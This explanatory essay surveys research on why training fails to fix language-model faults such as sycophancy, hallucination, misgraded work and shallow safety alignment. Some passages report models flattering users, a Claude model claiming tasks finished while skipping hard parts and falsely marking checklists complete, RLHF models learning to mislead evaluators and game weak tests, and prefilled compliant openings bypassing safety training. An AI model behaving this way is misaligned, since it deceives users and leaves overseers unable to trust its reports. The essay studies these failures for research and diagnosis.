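In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment of the cause, reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

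For example, suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point above agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 2 points above a correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreement leads by 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model agrees half the time, the best policy agrees in 2% of cases under the first weights and 88% under the second.

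The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the change, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed the parts one at a time. Testing each change alone had failed to reveal the problem, so a better test would start from the full update and remove the thumbs reward, the memory change and the new data in separate runs.

The tests before release missed the problem because none measured sycophancy. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. That response was a poor check on a model trained partly on users' approval, since both the reward and the test could favor agreement. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, lists changes to training methods and system prompts among the planned remedies.

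#### How much comes from preference training

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured whether reward models favor agreement on factual questions where the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a different model answer the same prompts with best-of-$n$ sampling. As $n$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, so the scores for the first model's answers predicted the direction of the change in the second model's.

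Other work from 2026 points to earlier stages of training. Yang and colleagues gave three models three sycophancy tests. After SFT, each model already scored at least 92% as high on every test as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50% on the test of opinions. On that test, Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after preference training, so SFT accounts for only 83% of the excess over 50%. Some of the SFT examples also came from frontier models that had gone through preference training themselves, so human preferences may have entered that way.

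*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 series of models through 741 saved versions. In most series, models gave in to users before any fine-tuning, and later training sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the average. But which questions a model gave in on depended mainly on its later training. For the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3, using the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions the final model would give in on. Using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%.

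These findings fit together if preference training increases agreement on some prompts and reduces it on others. Suppose agreement rises from 50% to 80% on 350 prompts and falls from 50% to 30% on the other 650. The average drops from 50% to 47.5%, even though the model does much worse on about a third of the prompts. A team that keeps seeing agreement on medical questions, for example, should compare scores from before and after training on those questions, since the average may not reveal an increase there.

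*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that a choice between two answers can't express everything a rater values, that agreement still serves as an easy sign of quality when the rest is lost, and that no amount of preference data can fix this. More data from the same raters would reproduce their bias. But the reward signal tracks truth better than this argument suggests. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reward models favored correction on most prompts, and Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic choices from Claude 2's reward model just by putting a request for truthful answers before the conversation.

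A direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. When agreement adds a constant $\Delta$ to the score, the penalty is $\Delta$. The method requires a detector that recognizes even polite or implied agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also only keeps agreement at its starting rate, which was already high in the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

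### Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance

Language models also hallucinate, which means they state plausible falsehoods. The model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to the gaps that pretraining leaves in a model's knowledge and to later grading that rewards the model for guessing.

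The argument about pretraining concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for such people about as often, and with nothing to go on, it will usually be wrong. In their simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

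$$\text{err} + \delta \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here err is the model's error rate, sr is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once), $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because its loss falls when the model's probabilities match the text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its $\delta$ would be large.

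That bound covers models after pretraining. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. They award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing would earn it about 700 points and produce about 300 false statements, while abstaining would earn it 600 points and produce none. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

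They propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$, stating it in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains from answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t.$$

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example would score 400 and the abstaining one 600. Kalai and colleagues want to add this rule to established tests, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing. Stating the threshold makes the grading fair, although a model might learn to abstain only when it detects that kind of grader.

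*Innovation* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, for having no notion of truth apart from the source of the documents. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is correct. The 2025 paper partly answers this by separating valid statements from errors without defining either by the documents. It still assumes that the training text contains no errors, but argues that errors in real text would tend to raise the error rate.

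Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that grading then increases it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain. Much of the dispute depends on how many questions a model has to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of facts, does arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is little use for most of what people ask a chatbot. Search helps a model answer more questions, though right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search fails.

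Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument about grading in *Nature* in April 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Results from that spring show that a model can answer most questions correctly and still rarely abstain on the rest. The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all questions right, so it answered about 37% wrongly and abstained on only 6%. A ranking by accuracy alone would treat those wrong answers the same as abstentions. But the three models differ in many ways besides grading, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the gap in their hallucination rates.

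Varying the reward gives better evidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with different rewards for abstaining, or answering "I don't know". Changing this reward shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, and a moderate reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.3, a model gains from answering only when it is more than 30% likely to be right. This works only if the model has some usable signal of its own uncertainty. If raising the reward makes a model abstain as often on questions it would get right as on those it would get wrong, its main problem is telling the two apart, which adjusting the reward won't fix.

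## When feedback carries no usable training signal

Even when the reward doesn't favor the failure, corrections can also fail because the score doesn't distinguish the right behavior from the wrong one. The grader may not notice the mistake, every attempt may earn the same score, or one score may cover so many steps that training can't separate the bad ones from the good. A team can then collect ratings for months without changing the behavior.

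### Mistakes the grader doesn't notice

Training can favor one behavior over another only if the grader scores them differently. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a more polished one that contains an error. Raters who spot the error choose the correct answer. Raters who miss it choose the polished answer 70% of the time. If raters spot the error with probability $d$, the correct answer wins with probability

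$$d + 0.3\,(1-d) = 0.3 + 0.7\,d,$$

which is below one half whenever $d$ is below about 29%. With a catch rate of 20%, the correct answer wins 44% of comparisons, and a reward model that learns from these choices scores the flawed answer 0.24 higher. With a catch rate of 50%, the correct answer wins 65% of comparisons and leads by 0.62. The same raters can therefore teach opposite lessons on easy and hard material.

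In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described failures that might come from such grading. He had worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer Anthropic models have since replaced. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly stopped early, reported that it had finished, and listed its work as if nothing were missing. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially those whose absence was hard to notice.

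In one case, Greenblatt asked the model to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets some operations continue while others wait. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, which it described as kept for compatibility. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In another case, a setup script for new machines printed errors, and the model reported only that the job was done. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it hadn't. It could therefore recognize the omission, but the skipped work may have been too hard for it. Greenblatt says many of his examples could reflect a lack of ability as well as a bad habit.

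Greenblatt's main hypothesis is that training rewards apparent success because developers can't grade hard-to-check work well. A model that quietly leaves out a tricky part may score better than one that tries it and visibly fails. He also suggests that models may have learned to stop early because long attempts in training failed when they ran out of context, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Poor grading should produce omissions mainly in the parts that graders can't check, while a context limit should produce them mainly late in long tasks. Greenblatt reports both patterns, so both causes may be at work.

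This is one expert's experience, without a defined sample or a control. Greenblatt often runs models unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, which he says probably makes the failures more frequent or more visible. One reader of the post, who works at an AI company, objected that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, and in the post he attributes the behavior to learned habits rather than deliberate sabotage. Another reader questioned his comparison with a dishonest colleague, because the same mistake in many separate sessions is more like a hundred junior employees each making it than one employee repeating it. A third pointed out that work can become easier to check with time. Nobody can reliably grade a strategy memo on the day it arrives, but developers could check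 its predictions six months later and train on the result.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these behaviors would greatly decline within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. He thought similar behavior would very likely persist on work where experts themselves often disagree. His countermeasures against early stopping only partly worked. Opus 4.5 often ignored a written instruction to work thoroughly. A checklist required before stopping helped, especially together with a separate AI reviewer, but the model sometimes declared the checklist complete when it wasn't. His final setup mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and more bloated. Since the same model finished more of its tasks under these checks, a lack of ability can't explain all of the omissions.

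### Approval that rises faster than correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for the effect in a controlled experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with 7 billion weights to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators, who were paid more for correct judgments, then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many to read carefully in three minutes.

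| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. The training method was the same, so the reward was probably the cause.

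The programs show how a model can learn the limits of its grader. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Before this training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test. Afterward, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators rely on tests even more.

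However, the experiment may not represent ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one setting and repeated the experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute that this experiment demonstrates it. The bugs were in the training, so the evaluators' error rates are still informative. Even before RLHF, people with a few minutes per item approved 30% to 47% of wrong outputs.

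### Planting known errors

A team can measure how often its graders catch errors by planting some in reports. It takes 100 reports that experts have checked thoroughly and writes a second version of each with one known flaw, such as an invented figure, a skipped step or a missing error message. It then mixes the flawed and clean reports and gives them to the usual graders, with the same time, tools and instructions as in training. Suppose the graders flag 22 of the flawed reports and 15 of the clean ones. The catch rate is 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 31%, but many of those catches may come from general suspicion rather than from spotting the planted flaw, since the graders also flagged 15% of the clean reports.

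The next step is to repeat the test and tell the graders which kind of flaw to look for. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating without such instructions, although persuasive write-ups occasionally fooled even reviewers who had them. If the catch rate rises to 80%, better instructions may be enough. If it stays low, the graders need more time, access to the files and logs behind the report, or results that only become available later. If the graders already caught 90% of the flaws in the first test, missed flaws are an unlikely cause, and the team should check whether the flaws graders notice lower the score.

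Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that almost perfectly detects flawed code from a model deliberately trained to sabotage programs. The probe did no better than chance on the errors of their own RLHF model. A good test set therefore also includes real failures found by slow, labor-intensive checking. A team should repeat the test after each round of training, because a model trained against a grader may learn to make the errors that the grader misses.

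### When every attempt earns the same score

Even a perfect grader teaches nothing through comparison if all the attempts are equally bad. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, samples a group of $n$ answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, give the standard formula for the advantage of answer $i$, the factor by which its reward scales the update:

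$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R},$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar R$ is the group's average and $s_R$ is the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, the numerator is zero for every answer, so the group contributes no gradient from the reward. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

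If the model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, the share of groups without any success is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{16} \approx 98.4\%.$$

About 16 out of 1,000 such prompts produce an update from the reward. Groups in which every answer succeeds produce no update either, so the share of groups that do is $1-(1-p)^{16}-p^{16}$, where $p$ is the success rate.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
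|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 56.0% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 14.9% |

Larger groups help. With 1,000 attempts per prompt, 63% of groups would contain a success at the 0.1% rate, but each group would take more than 60 times as much compute to generate. Pass@k can detect an ability at such low success rates, even though ordinary training almost never samples it.

### Why the gradient can vanish even without bad luck

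Rare sampling isn't the only obstacle. Imagine a model with a single weight $w$ that gives the right one of two answers with probability $p = \sigma(w)$. If the right answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the expected reward is $p$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{dw} = p\,(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.001$ the slope is about 0.001, even if the developers calculate it exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answer uses the loss $-\log p$, whose slope has size $1-p$, or 0.999. One correct demonstration therefore pushes the weight about 1,000 times as hard as the reward does.

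Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version for language models. Let $V(x)$ be the expected reward on prompt $x$, and $\text{std}(r)$ the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers to it. Then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\text{std}(r)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the answer length and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's raw outputs respond to changes in its weights. If the rewards barely vary, the gradient must be small, however bad the average reward is. A faulty habit that the model shows almost every time is a typical case.

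The team found many prompts of this kind in three of the seven datasets of a text generation benchmark. To rule out unlucky sampling as the cause, they also built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on examples where the rewards started out nearly identical, while supervised training on the same examples quickly reached the maximum. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, compared with 0.54 when supervised training came first. Higher learning rates and more random sampling didn't help.

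The models were small and old, and none of the rewards came from human preferences, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems. But the mathematics doesn't depend on the model's age. Common optimizers rescale the gradient, but they rescale a whole batch at once, so prompts with almost no gradient still contribute little compared with the others.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

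Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. If a reward model always scores a correction 0.01 above an agreeing answer, its accuracy is perfect. But with a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that gives corrections 10% of the time before training will give them only 10.9% of the time at the optimum.

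Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound that scales as the reward's variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times larger.

The experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion weights and took an existing reward model's scores as the "true" reward. One of the reward models compared kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between scores, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11. Five others ranked only 59% to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate one raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. Across all the rewards tested, the gain in true reward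 after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped producing improvement sooner, and the true reward could even fall. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may barely distinguish between the answers of another. A team that reuses a reward model on a new policy should measure the variance again.

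### Reading the scores on failing cases

A team can check whether a persistent failure has this cause by sampling answers to the failing prompts and logging the mean and spread of their rewards. It should also label a few hundred of the answers by hand, to see whether the rewards differ between answers that show the failure and answers that don't.

| Rewards on the failing prompts | Likely explanation |
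|---|---|
| Low, with almost no spread | The model produces no successes to reinforce |
| High, with almost no spread | The grader doesn't notice the failure |
| Well spread, but unrelated to the failure | The score measures something else |
| Well spread, and lower for failures | The score contains a signal, and the problem lies further along |

Sixteen identical scores aren't enough to place a prompt in the first row, because a prompt with a success rate as high as 17% could still fail all 16 times. The team should also record the size of the reward gradient for each failing prompt before averaging it with the rest of the batch, since a normal batch gradient can hide failing prompts that contribute nothing. They should then compare it with the gradients for prompts that training did fix. If the scores are well spread but the gradient is still tiny, the cause may be a bug or a setting that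 limits updates.

If the model produces no successes, the team can supply one correct demonstration for each of a small number of failing prompts, train on those briefly, and then resume reinforcement learning. In the NarrativeQA experiment, supervised training on 1% of the inputs, with 40% of the usual steps, let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training. The team can judge progress by the success rate on similar prompts without demonstrations. If it rises from 0.1% to 5%, the share of useful groups rises from 1.6% to 56%, and reinforcement learning can continue. A lasting improvement suggests that the lack of successes was the obstacle.

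Other results suggest different causes. If the model reproduces the demonstrations but still fails on similar prompts, it may have memorized them and may need more examples or more capacity. If the success rate rises and then falls during reinforcement learning, the reward probably favors the failure.

### One score for thousands of steps

A robot that issues a command every 20 milliseconds makes 1,500 decisions in a 30-second attempt, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If the grader scores only the outcome, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and the answer is correct only if all ten are right. About 11% of solutions succeed, and the failed ones still contain 7.8 correct steps on average. Training makes those correct steps less likely along with the mistakes.

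Over many attempts the errors partly average out, because wrong steps occur only in failed solutions. But the signal for any one step is weak, because getting that step right raises the chance of success only from zero to 13%. If a grader scored the step itself, the score would reflect the full difference between right and wrong.

Zhang and colleagues studied problems that models still failed after this kind of training. They trained three models on 4,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For two of the models, they also tried longer training and up to eight times as many problems, with little improvement. They then took the training problems that each model still failed in all four attempts and asked it to revise its answers after one of three kinds of feedback. These were a bare statement that the solution was incorrect, the same statement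 with the correct final answer, and a step-by-step critique written by GPT-4o.

| Model | Training problems still failed | Fixed after "incorrect" | Fixed after "incorrect" and the final answer | Fixed after a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

Once it had an explanation, Qwen2.5-7B-Base could therefore solve more than half of the problems it had still failed after training. The two short forms of feedback may have helped only by giving the model more tries. Its revisions after "incorrect" succeeded about 2% of the time, and four fresh attempts at that rate would solve about 8% of problems.

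Some of the critiques also described the right approach, though, and the example printed in the paper includes the correct answer. The answer alone hardly helped, so leaked answers probably don't explain the result, but leaked methods might. A team running this test on its own failures should compare four conditions: fresh attempts, the word "incorrect", a note that marks only the first wrong step, and a full critique. If fresh attempts do as well as the rest, the model needed more samples. If marking the wrong step is enough, credit assignment was the obstacle. If only the full critique works, the model probably lacked a method, and demonstrations would supply it more directly. If nothing works, the model may lack the capacity, or the critiques may be poor. GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of Qwen2.5-7B-Base's wrong answers.

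### Training on explanations and on single steps

Zhang and colleagues used these critiques in a training method called Critique-GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model revises its answers using the critiques, and the algorithm adds one revision, a correct one if available, to every seven original answers. If the revision is correct, the group has seven failures and one success, so the rewards differ and the group produces an update. The method also gives extra weight to correct tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

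Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 41.2% across eight tests after ordinary GRPO and 47.1% after Critique-GRPO. Explanations account for only part of the gain. Removing the KL penalty added 1.5 points, training on revisions added 0.6, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1. That last change acts on the revisions, so it only helps when there are revisions. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.8% after ordinary GRPO, 68.1% with critiques it wrote itself, and 68.3% with critiques from GPT-4o, so a stronger model's knowledge can't explain the whole gain.

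Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect faster learning. If a solution has ten steps with five options each, and the score shows only whether the whole solution is right, a blind search may have to try all $5^{10}$ combinations, nearly 10 million. If feedback identifies the first wrong step, the search needs at most about $10 \times 5 = 50$ tries. A trained model doesn't search blindly, and a critique may point to the wrong step, so the real advantage is much smaller.

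Rewards for single steps are another way to locate errors. A program or reward model scores each intermediate step instead of giving one score at the end, and training adjusts that step accordingly. Zhang and colleagues compared Critique-GRPO with PRIME-Zero, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with such rewards. Critique-GRPO scored higher on all five mathematics tests, including 70% against 54% on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, and used 4,000 training problems instead of 46,000. But the PRIME-Zero figures come from another paper with a different training setup, so the difference may not be due to the kind of feedback. The numbers don't show a clear benefit from step rewards either, because Oat-Zero, which had rewards only for final answers, beat PRIME-Zero on three of the five tests. A fair test would train the same model on the same problems with each kind of feedback and count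 how many persistent failures remain.

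## When training changes the output and leaves the mechanism

Even when a grader can separate good answers from bad ones, training can make the bad ones rare without removing the computation that produced them. The training loss depends only on the model's outputs for the training prompts, so any weight change that improves those outputs lowers the loss, whether it removes the faulty computation or only counteracts it. If it only counteracts it, the failure can come back on prompts where the counteracting change is too weak.

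### Why a small change is enough

We can model a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's mistake as $z = ws + b$, where $s$ measures how strongly the user insists, $w$ is the weight on insistence, and $b$ is a constant added just before the output. The chatbot agrees with probability $\sigma(z)$. Before training, $w = 4$ and $b = -1$. Every training prompt has $s = 1$, so $z = 3$ and the chatbot initially agrees 95% of the time.

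Corrections push $z$ down. Because $s$ is 1, $w$ and $b$ get the same gradient and fall at the same rate. When $z$ reaches −3, $w$ is 1, $b$ is −4, and the chatbot agrees only 5% of the time. But when a user insists five times as strongly, $z$ is $5 - 4 = 1$, and the chatbot agrees 73% of the time.

Setting $w$ to 0 and $b$ to −3 would have removed the habit, but it gives exactly the same answers on the training prompts as the solution that training found, so its loss is no lower. In this example, gradient descent finds the solution nearest to the starting weights, and the gradient shrinks once the wrong answer becomes rare. In RLHF, the KL penalty also discourages moving away from the starting model.

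### Toxic vectors that survived training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a surviving mechanism in GPT2-medium, a small early language model that they trained to avoid toxic text. Each of its 24 layers contains a block of 4,096 pairs of vectors, and the block's output is

$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} g(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}_i)\,\mathbf{v}_i.$$

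The vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal state at one token. The key $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines how strongly pair $i$ responds to that state, and the value $\mathbf{v}_i$ is what the pair adds to it. The function $g$ is near zero for negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones.

To find the pairs that promote toxic text, the team trained a probe that recognized toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for values that point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Several of these values made insults and swear words more likely. The team then gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and scored its output with an automated detector. Subtracting one of the values from the model's final state lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305, which is evidence that these directions affect the output.

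Next, the team trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Toxicity fell to 0.208 after about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. But the toxic values, like the rest of the network, had barely changed. Tiny changes to many vectors in earlier layers had together shifted the internal state so that it triggered the toxic key-value pairs less.

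For example, a thousand shifts of 0.0018 each could lower $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{k}$ from 2 to 0.2, cutting the pair's contribution by 94%. Multiplying the key by ten would bring the product back to 2. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven toxic keys by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Tenfold scaling is a strong intervention, and scaling seven unrelated keys by the same factor would be a useful control. Still, the result shows that the trained model retained what it needed to produce toxic text.

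Jain and colleagues reported something similar in their 2023 paper, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks and found that training usually added a thin "wrapper" over the old abilities, which came back after a few steps of further training. The wrappers were in late layers, while the change in GPT2-medium was spread across the network. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference, since it discourages large local changes and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include it. Training the same model with and without the penalty would test this.

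A mechanism that survives training is not always a fault. A model that moderates comments, for example, has to represent toxicity to recognize it. A surviving mechanism explains a persistent failure only if it is active in the cases that still fail. If it is, one possible repair is to train only the weights involved, as Lee and colleagues suggested. *A Few Bad Neurons* later used a similar approach against sycophancy.

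### Corrections to the first few words

Safety training can also be shallow in that it mainly changes how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained chat models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The difference was concentrated in the first few tokens. Base models refused most harmful requests if the researchers started the answer with words such as "I cannot". When the researchers started the answer with a few words of compliance instead, safety-trained models often went on to give the harmful answer.

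A team can run the same comparison on its own failure. It takes a fixed answer $y$ that shows the failure and measures, at each position $t$,

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the correction. If $D_t$ averages 2.5 over the first three tokens of an agreeing answer and 0.05 after the tenth, the chatbot has learned not to open with agreement, but once it has begun to agree, it continues much as before. To check this, the team can start answers with "You're right" and count how often the chatbot still corrects the mistake. The fixed answer has to be a bad one. After a good opening, even the uncorrected model may continue well, so a small difference there is no cause for concern.

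Qi and colleagues also tried a repair by adding training examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The models trained this way resisted several common attacks better. The equivalent for the chatbot would be answers that begin by agreeing and then correct the mistake. This teaches a model to recover from a bad start, but the training may not carry over from chat to tasks where the model acts as an agent.

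### Corrections that attach to wording

A correction may also stick to the words of the training examples instead of their meaning. DPO is prone to this because of how it scores answers. A language model trained with DPO acts as its own reward model, with the score

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This is an implicit reward model. An explicit one computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same loss.

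The effect is easiest to see with one-word answers. When the preferred answer is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No", the DPO loss depends on the difference between their log-probabilities, which equals the difference between the raw scores the network gives the two words. If the internal representations stay fixed, training raises the score for "Yes" and lowers the score for "No", but doesn't change the difference between the scores for "Certainly" and "Never". Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that in this setting an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on new words, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can rank new words correctly if the network represents "Certainly" and "Yes" in similar ways.

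The researchers then tested four models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. According to the theory, this can happen because words that could fill the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so raising the probability of one can lower that of another with the same meaning.

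The gap was smaller with ordinary preference data and six models of 1 to 8 billion weights. Implicit reward models generally did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but did as well or better on new subjects. Another possible explanation for the gap was that implicit reward models have a harder task, since they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a round trip through every point of a network. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of new pairs of answers correctly, although it couldn't write a single valid route.

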